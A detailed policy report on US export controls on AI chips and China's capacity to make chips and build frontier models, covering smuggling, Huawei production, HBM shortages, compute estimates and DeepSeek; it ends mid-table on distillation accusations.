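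As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require such checks for exported AI chips starting 180 days after enactment, and license holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. By late November 2026 the bill was on course to become part of the annual defense bill, with support from OpenAI and other leading AI developers, according to Eastland and Diaz. Nvidia disclosed in December 2025 that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location in a similar way, so the basic technique doesn't need new hardware.

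A mandatory location check could cost American companies some lawful sales. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Buyers in other countries might also object to hardware that reports to a foreign government, even if it reports only its location.

Location checks also would not stop a developer in Beijing from renting a chip that stays in Johor, so restricting remote access would still depend on the November rule. And a requirement for future exports would not cover the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

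## Can China make the chips itself?

Yes, but Chinese AI chips are weaker than American ones, and Chinese factories produce far fewer of them. Huawei, the telecoms company that leads the effort, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit, and many of the processors made are defective. US controls on chipmaking equipment, memory and foreign factories contribute to both problems.

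### The steps in making an AI chip

An AI accelerator contains one or more processor dies and several stacks of HBM in a single package. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has two processor dies and eight memory stacks.

| Step | What the United States restricts | What China can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Some design software, and most dealings with listed companies such as Huawei | Design capable processors, with weaker software for the people who program them |
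| Making the processor | Advanced chipmaking machines and the use of foreign factories | Make 7-nanometer-class chips, with many defects |
| Making the memory | HBM itself and the machines that make advanced memory | Make large amounts of ordinary memory but little HBM |
| Packaging | Foreign packagers' handling of certain chips | Package chips at home, though advanced capacity is scarce |

Design is the step where China depends least on foreign suppliers. Huawei has designed AI processors since before the 2022 controls, and Cambricon and several other Chinese companies sell their own, but they still use American design software. In 2022, BIS restricted the software used to design chips with the newest type of transistor. In mid-2025 it required licenses for nearly all sales of chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade truce.

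Software for using the chips is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

### Making small circuits without EUV

A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The smallest detail it can print depends on the wavelength of the light:

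smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens system gathers, and k depends on the process and is usually about 0.3. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers. The best have an aperture of 1.35 and can print lines and gaps each about 40 nanometers wide, so the pattern repeats about every 80 nanometers. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can print patterns that repeat about every 30 nanometers. The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, ship one to China.

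The tightest patterns on a 7-nanometer chip repeat every 30 to 40 nanometers ("7-nanometer" is a marketing label, not a measurement). A factory with only DUV machines can still make them by printing and etching one layer of the circuit in two or four rounds. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips this way in 2018. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was doing the same by 2022, and in 2023 a 7-nanometer processor it made appeared in a Huawei phone.

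The extra rounds take up machine time and materials, and the factory must align each one with the last to within a few nanometers. Every added step is another chance to create a defect. A simple formula relates defects to yield, the share of dies that work:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Large dies are affected most. The next table compares a phone processor of 1 square centimeter with an AI die of 7 square centimeters, which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print.

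| Defects per cm² | Yield of a phone processor | Yield of an AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 93% | 61% |
| 0.13 | 88% | 40% |
| 0.23 | 79% | 20% |

According to the undated article *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?*, Huawei's yields reportedly rose from 20% to 40% by early 2025, against a target of 60%. By the formula, Huawei's manufacturer would have to cut defects almost in half to reach 60%. In practice, chip companies also sell dies with a few broken cores switched off, so they can use more dies than the formula predicts.

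A wafer has room for about 75 dies of this size, which yields 30 good dies at a 40% yield and 45 at 60%. Each good die therefore costs 50% more at the lower yield. That would ruin a company competing with TSMC for customers, but Huawei's customers in China can't freely buy from TSMC or Nvidia, so they pay the higher price and production continues.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to send China certain machines essential for making advanced chips, such as processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below. It also restricted nearly all other items subject to the EAR if they were going to a Chinese factory that made such chips. American citizens and companies could no longer support those factories, for example by installing or servicing machines, without a license.

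The following October, BIS added more machines and extended the license requirement to Macau and the other D:5 countries. Mondaq interpreted the additions as an attempt to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted. In September 2024, according to SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's trade association, BIS added controls on technology for gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC and Samsung use in their newest chips.

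In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to listed foreign-made machines that contain even one American chip, and told exporters to presume that all of them do, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. For a short list of critical machines, the rule covers shipments to anywhere in China. For most others, it covers only shipments to factories that BIS has singled out on its Entity List for advanced chipmaking. BIS added 140 entries to that list the same day.

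Japan and the Netherlands, which BIS exempted, have their own controls. Japan's cover 23 types of equipment, including machines for etching, coating and cleaning wafers. The Dutch government began requiring licenses for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September 2023 and added two older models a year later. Neither government's rules name China as the target.

These controls have two weaknesses. Chinese factories bought many DUV machines before the restrictions and can keep using them. Controls on specific factories are also easier to evade than countrywide controls, because a company can order a machine for a factory that makes older chips and then use it elsewhere. To address the second weakness, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would direct US agencies to press allied governments for countrywide controls on "key chokepoint" equipment and a presumption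 of denial on shipments to important Chinese factories.

Foreign companies' factories in China posed a separate problem. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had permission to send American equipment to their own Chinese plants without individual licenses. In 2025 the Commerce Department called this a loophole and decided to end it. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) reports that the department planned to license equipment that kept the plants running but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. SK Hynix made about 35% of its DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, in China at the time. Reuters reported around the end of 2025 that Washington had given the companies annual licenses for 2026.

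### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's early AI processors until a US rule cut off Huawei's access in September 2020. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had already stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

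The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the weaknesses that a designer can exploit with such an order. The designer can understate the chip's performance, and its contract may forbid the factory to analyze the design file. The factory may also ship bare dies to a separate packaging company, which can combine two dies that are each under the limit into one chip above it. In 2023 BIS told factories to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later found that chips with fewer could also exceed the limits.

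SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so the stockpile would make about 1.45 million chips, equal on paper to 1.2 million H100s. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, the total would be 870,000 H100-equivalents, which still exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. But the dies are useless without memory, so Huawei may not have turned all of them into working chips.

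BIS responded in January 2025 by putting 14 companies in China, including Sophgo, and two in Singapore on its Entity List. It also stopped relying on what designers told factories. Under its new rule, factories and packagers had to presume that a processor made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below was a restricted AI chip. They could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- BIS had approved the designer.
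- The designer qualified as "authorized" because it came from a trusted country and met other conditions.
- The factory, or a packager BIS had approved, confirmed that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

But the rule had little effect for most of the next two years. Chris McGuire, the former US official, told ChinaTalk that "various arcane regulatory reasons" had kept it from applying. This was probably because the presumption only classified the chip, while the license requirement for most destinations came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. TSMC could have presumed that a chip was restricted and still shipped it without a license to a designer's office in Singapore, for example, if it didn't know the designer had a Chinese parent company.

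The November 2026 rule corrects this by tying the license requirement to the designer instead of the destination. According to National Law Review (2026), it also closes the transistor-count route for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. A Chinese designer therefore can't escape the presumption by having a factory or packager vouch for its chip.

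The change also affects companies that don't make AI chips. McGuire said Xiaomi will need a license to have TSMC make a 3-nanometer phone processor, which could help American suppliers such as Qualcomm. He supported the restriction because Chinese companies had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. ChinaTalk complained that there had been no consequences for this. A well-hidden front company could still get around the new rule, as Huawei's supplier got around the earlier checks.

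### The shortage of memory

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips has come from South Korea. The Ascend 910C still uses stacks from SK Hynix and Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Since BIS restricted HBM exports at the end of 2024, Chinese companies have had to draw on stockpiles, smuggle HBM in or make their own.

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, is the most likely domestic supplier of HBM. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, CXMT had a record year in 2026, but no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume by late November. CXMT's capacity for ordinary memory is a poor guide to its capacity for HBM, because HBM makers must also drill thousands of vertical connections through each die and stack eight or more dies without breaking any, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

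In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei wants to sell three times as many of its newer Ascend 950PR. It advertises its own brand of HBM for the 950 series but, as Downing notes, hasn't named the manufacturer. If a Chinese factory makes the memory, China is further along than SemiAnalysis expected, but if the memory comes from old stockpiles, Huawei will eventually run out.

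### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's production differ because they include different chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis forecast four times as many, but its figure included chips that Huawei assembled from its stockpile of TSMC dies. Those chips were a one-time gain, so they are weak evidence of what China can make itself.

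JP Morgan counted only dies made in China, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The Institute for Progress, whose figures Feith quotes in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, converted Huawei's output into Nvidia B300 equivalents.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's output | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 507,000 | Ascend chips shipped, many with TSMC dies |
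| SemiAnalysis | 2025 (forecast) | 805,000 | Same |
| JP Morgan | 2025 (forecast) | 600,000–650,000 | Large dies made in China |
| JP Morgan | 2026 (forecast) | 800,000–850,000 | Same |
| Huawei's reported target | 2026 | About 750,000 | Ascend 950PR chips only |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 (forecast) | 62,000–160,000 | B300-equivalents |

The last two rows are more consistent than they appear. A 950-series chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 750,000 of them equal about 380,000 H100s, or 110,000 B300s, which is in the middle of the Institute for Progress's range. The institute expects American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, about 60 times as many. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the same 750,000 chips at under 1% of American output, and Epoch AI's limit of 4% compares Huawei with Nvidia alone.

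SMIC seems to have room to make many more processors. SemiAnalysis estimated that its capacity for chips at 7 nanometers and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those numbers conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says SMIC reportedly wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometer capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a lower starting point of about 20,000.

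At 30 good dies per wafer, meeting JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 would take about 27,500 wafers a year, or 2,300 a month. That is 4% of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity and 11% of the smaller estimate. Even allowing for phone processors and worse yields, a shortage of factory capacity doesn't explain such low output. This supports SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit. Low yields would still matter, particularly as Huawei moves to harder manufacturing processes.

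Huawei's AI chip sales are limited by supply rather than demand. Tom's Hardware reports that orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent helped raise its expected AI chip revenue to about $12 billion in 2026, from $7.5 billion in 2025. At its annual conference in September, the company conceded that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has also raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, a version with faster memory, by 60% because of component shortages.

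### How Huawei's best chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's newest chips have lower total processing performance (TPP) than the chip they replace. The table uses the companies' published specifications, and the figures for the 950 series come from plans Huawei announced in 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1,600 |
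| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 22,000 |

The drop in TPP is partly due to a change in number format. The 950 series supports the 8-bit format that many developers now use for training, and does about 1,000 trillion operations a second in it. The 910C doesn't support that format, so it has to use 16-bit numbers and does about 800 trillion. The 950 is therefore somewhat faster for many customers despite its lower TPP.

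Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the TPP of Huawei's 950DT and 5.5 times its memory bandwidth. It has about 11 times the TPP of the 910C and about 7 times its memory bandwidth. The gap has grown quickly. In late 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American chips had about five times the TPP of the best Chinese ones, and expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce. A guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expected a ratio of 26 for the chips that Nvidia and Huawei plan to release in 2027.

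Huawei has since moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei says each generation has roughly double the computing power of the last. That would bring the 960DT level with the H100 about five years after Nvidia released it.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and has about 1.9 times the TPP of an Nvidia rack with 72 B200s, but draws several times as much power. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which on paper would match about 80,000 H100s. It intends to use them to run its models. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's own data center at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia,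 has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls argue that they pushed China to build an industry it would otherwise have built more slowly. Spending and sales have both risen since 2022:

| Measure | Before October 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, size of each round | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
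| Spending on chipmaking equipment in China | About $30 billion (2021) | About $50 billion (2024) |
| Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales | Nearly all | Zero in May 2026, according to Jensen Huang |

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in December 2024 that China had responded to the equipment restrictions by supporting chip research, building more facilities and funding domestic toolmakers. Huawei has launched a toolmaking company, SiCarrier, and is building its own factories. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026 and didn't give Nvidia or AMD the same early access. Developers had little reason to tune models for Huawei's chips when they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

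But China's push to make its own chips is much older than the controls. BIS notes that Chinese leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. Beijing set up the national fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the next year, set targets for replacing foreign chips. CXMT was founded in 2016. The fund's second round, raised before the October 2022 controls, was 47% larger than its first, and its third was 69% larger than its second. The larger increase could reflect some acceleration, but three rounds are too few to separate the effect of the controls from an existing upward trend.

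Equipment spending is also a poor measure of self-sufficiency, because much of the money went to foreign suppliers. Chinese factories had good reason to buy machines before the next restriction. The purchases gave them more capacity but also made them more dependent on foreign parts and maintenance.

Nvidia's loss of market share doesn't closely match the timing of the controls. Nvidia kept most of the Chinese market for more than two years after the October 2022 controls, and lost it only after the H20 license requirement of April 2025 and Beijing's own limits on purchases. The controls probably strengthened Beijing's determination to make its own chips, since they showed that Washington could cut off supply, but by 2026 China was choosing to keep American chips out. Huang's figure of zero market share also leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and Nvidia's licensed sales picked up later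 that year.

The critics' argument is strongest on demand. Controls on finished chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers now help pay for its next designs. But without the controls on factories, equipment and memory, Huawei could have kept ordering processors from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, and would almost certainly be selling better chips in larger numbers. So far these supply limits have mattered more than the added demand, as Huawei's price increases and unfilled orders show.

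That could change if CXMT learns to make HBM in volume or China builds a working EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, even with the growth it forecasts in Chinese manufacturing.

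## Have the controls slowed China's frontier AI?

The export controls have probably slowed China's frontier AI. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, in large part because of the controls, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to nine months, depending on the measure. Nobody has been able to determine how much of that delay comes from the controls, because Chinese developers have made up for missing chips by renting them abroad, buying smuggled ones and learning from American models.

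### How much computing power each country has

In its newest national figures, based on customs records and domestic production data, Epoch AI found that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026. If the shares were the same then, the United States had about 14 million and China about 2 million.

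Other estimates range from much lower to much higher:

| Estimate | What it counts | China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips physically in China | About 10% of the world total, or 2 million H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8–4.8 million) |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | The same, with a new model | About 6 million H100-equivalents, if the 1.2 million it rents are a fifth |
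| Institute for Progress | The leading developers in each country | One-sixteenth of what the American developers have |

ChinaTalk's April total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is higher than Epoch AI's mainly because it includes about a million that Chinese companies rented abroad. Without them, the total is 1.8 million. ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million in two ways, by adding up chips from every source and by working out how much computing power China's models would need. The agreement between the two methods gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk is confident only that it is right to within an order of magnitude.

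The Institute for Progress compares developers rather than countries, and China's chips are spread among many companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's estimate of China's share implies for the whole country.

Some of the disagreement comes from the unit used to count chips, the H100-equivalent, which compares them by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H20 therefore counts as 15% of an H100, even though it can be the better chip for serving models. The unit also relies on Huawei's advertised speeds. The *Compute Forecast* from the website Europe 2031 measures electric power instead and puts China's share at about 11%, based on Epoch AI's data on who owns chips. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so this method overstates China's share of computing capacity. Ownership data also don't show who uses the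 chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on.

All of these figures could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

### Whether China would have had more chips without the controls

Chinese companies have tried to buy many more chips than they got. By May 2026 they had asked BIS for permission to import 3.4 million chips, apparently mostly H200s or similar. Those chips would have more computing power than ChinaTalk thought China had from all sources. Some buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut their orders, and Beijing would probably have blocked some of the imports. But even half of the chips would have nearly doubled the computing power inside China.

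H20 sales suggest that the October 2023 rule more than halved the computing power Chinese buyers got for each dollar. According to Epoch AI, they spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the US began requiring a license for the chip in April 2025, and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $35,000 each, the same money would have bought more than 500,000 H100s. The H20's fast memory made up for some of the loss when companies used it to serve models.

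Low revenue is the main alternative explanation for the shortage. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. This explains the shortage well for startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax, but less well for ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large profitable businesses and applied for far more chips than BIS approved.

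The Institute for Progress estimated that if Chinese developers could buy H200s freely, they could build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, though they would pay roughly 50% more for training. A chip one generation behind is therefore a modest handicap for a buyer who can get enough of them, and the controls matter mostly because they limit how many chips Chinese developers can get.

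### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
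| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | Scores of the top model from each country | 2.7% |

The four-month figure measures how far open models trail closed ones, not how far China trails the United States. It is relevant because Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best models, but it excludes closed Chinese models, and the leading open model could be American. The gap has not been shrinking on this measure. Edwards and Emberson (2026) note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis found a lag of three months.

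Epoch AI also reports that open models trailed by an average of 8 points on its index, and that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months. The two results can both be right because the frontier advances in jumps. A new American model can open a wide gap in points overnight, even if a Chinese model has just matched the previous American model, which is only a few months old.

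The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute concentrates on abilities that matter for security, such as hacking, so its result may not hold for other abilities.

Stanford's report concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure of about 3% in October. But a small percentage can represent several months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, where the leading models scored about 150 in late 2025, a 2.7% gap would be 4 points, or three to four months. Stanford uses a different scale,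 so this conversion is only illustrative, but it removes most of the apparent conflict with the other measures.

These comparisons all depend on when companies release their models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's average for this reason, bringing it to nine months. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve, which is where a chip shortage hurts most directly.

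Perceptions of the gap between US and Chinese models have changed faster than measurements of it. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed near the frontier at a 40% lower price, and an Axios headline declared the race even (*China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that Chinese models have nonetheless consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to as much as nine months.

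### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek's releases have shaped the argument over the controls more than any other episode. The company, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. Commentators compared DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $6 million with the tens of millions that American companies were spending, and many concluded that China had caught up. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

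The $6 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplies the time its chips ran by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million H800-hours × $2 per hour = $5.58 million

That is 2,048 chips running for about 57 days. The report states that the sum covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The sum also excludes the price of the chips, staff salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of that later training at $294,000, using 512 H800s. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

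V3's final run was small as well as cheap. Engineers often estimate the size of a run this way:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the training run took about 3.3e24 operations. The estimate is six times higher for GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost two years earlier, and about 150 times higher for Grok 4.

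Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, said the episode showed that the controls had failed, arguing that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. The V3 report supports part of this. It describes training in 8-bit arithmetic and carefully scheduling traffic between chips, both of which helped get around the H800's slow links.

Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had used chips that the 2022 rule failed to restrict. Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed that gap, according to ChinaTalk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was in line with how much the price of a given level of performance usually falls each year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's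 problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Supporters are right that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the October 2023 limits would have kept out, so V3 shows little about whether those limits work. But V3 is evidence against a stronger claim sometimes made for the controls, that a developer without the best chips can't get near the frontier, because DeepSeek came within a year of it using about 2,000 deliberately weakened chips.

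### The chips behind newer Chinese models

The evidence about more recent models suggests that the leading Chinese developers still train on American chips, including chips that were illegal to export to China.

- In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries had installed the chips in data centers in countries where they were allowed, waited for inspectors to leave, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China.
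- In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not explain how the government knew.
- In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand. Gear Live notes that nobody has tested the allegation in any legal proceeding.
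- Will DePue, as noted earlier, found signs of Blackwell training in six leading Chinese models.

Each of these sources is weak on its own. The press reports and official statements rest on anonymous or undisclosed evidence, and officials had a policy to defend. DePue's analysis, which ChinaTalk cites, relies on traces in the models that other engineers can examine. But developers can hide such traces, and the official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to do so. Finding no sign of Blackwells in a model therefore wouldn't show that the developer hadn't used them.

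If the reports are accurate, Chinese developers made their recent progress with some of the restricted hardware, so that progress can't show that the controls don't matter.

DeepSeek has also been moving toward Huawei's chips and tuned its V4 model for them. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) calculated that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the refinement that follows a model's initial training. It found no proof that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for initial training, the task that demands the most from chips.

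Another Chinese company does appear to have trained a large model from scratch on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham estimated that the run used 1e25 operations, about three times as many as V3's, and found Meituan's account technically plausible, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. The chips were probably in the same class as Huawei's Ascend 910B. LongCat's benchmark results are close to those of smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

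Cunningham then asked what it would take to train a model like Kimi K3 on Huawei's newest chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained K3 on, so he assumed the same amount as for LongCat and estimated about 2.4e25 operations, a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

| Cluster | Time for a run the size of K3's |
|---|---|
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | About 5 days |
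| 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | About 49 days (range 33–146) |

The wide range for Huawei reflects uncertainty about how often chips would fail and how long they would wait for one another. The final training run is only a small part of developing a model, and Cunningham estimated that the whole program would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year. Huawei could supply that many, since it planned to sell about 750,000 of a closely related chip in 2026, but the developer would be competing for them with every other large customer in China. By this estimate, China could still train a K3 without American chips under the controls, but would need about ten times as much chip time.

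### What Chinese developers say about chip shortages

Chinese executives have complained about limited computing power throughout the controls, and their complaints became more specific in 2026. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes how several of them publicly lowered expectations of overtaking the United States that January. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his team used most of its computing power to serve customers.

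After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that its shortage could worsen over the next two years. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports both statements and adds that Alibaba will increasingly train Qwen on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

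Executives have reasons to exaggerate the effects of a chip shortage. Blaming a shortage for a late model is more comfortable than admitting to poor engineering, and warnings about shortages can win subsidies at home. Some executives have been more confident. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won’t take that long". But Lau's statement is fairly strong evidence, because the president of a listed company gains little by telling investors that its products will be late.

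Lin's account also supports the earlier point that a shortage can hold a developer back without blocking any particular training run.

### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips

Stockpiles explain some of the early resilience. Before October 2023, Chinese companies legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s with the combined computing power of about 217,000 H100s, by ChinaTalk's count. That was more than the 160,000 needed in the example of a Grok 4-sized training run, although no single company had them all. The advantage fades as those chips age. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since stockpiled more advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times, which expects smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to be hurt more by the November rule.

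Efficient methods also help, but they explain less than the DeepSeek episode suggested. A chip shortage gives engineers a reason to economize but leaves them with fewer chips for testing ideas. ChinaTalk, drawing on work by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, sees little reason to expect that developers with few chips will find better methods faster than those with many. Developers with few chips can still copy methods quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several developers likewise built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first.

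Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is the most disputed explanation. CNAS (2026) points out that it is often legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and some sell tools for it. The controversy concerns developers who copy a rival's model without permission. American companies and officials made a series of accusations in 2026:

| Date | Accuser | Allegation |
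|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
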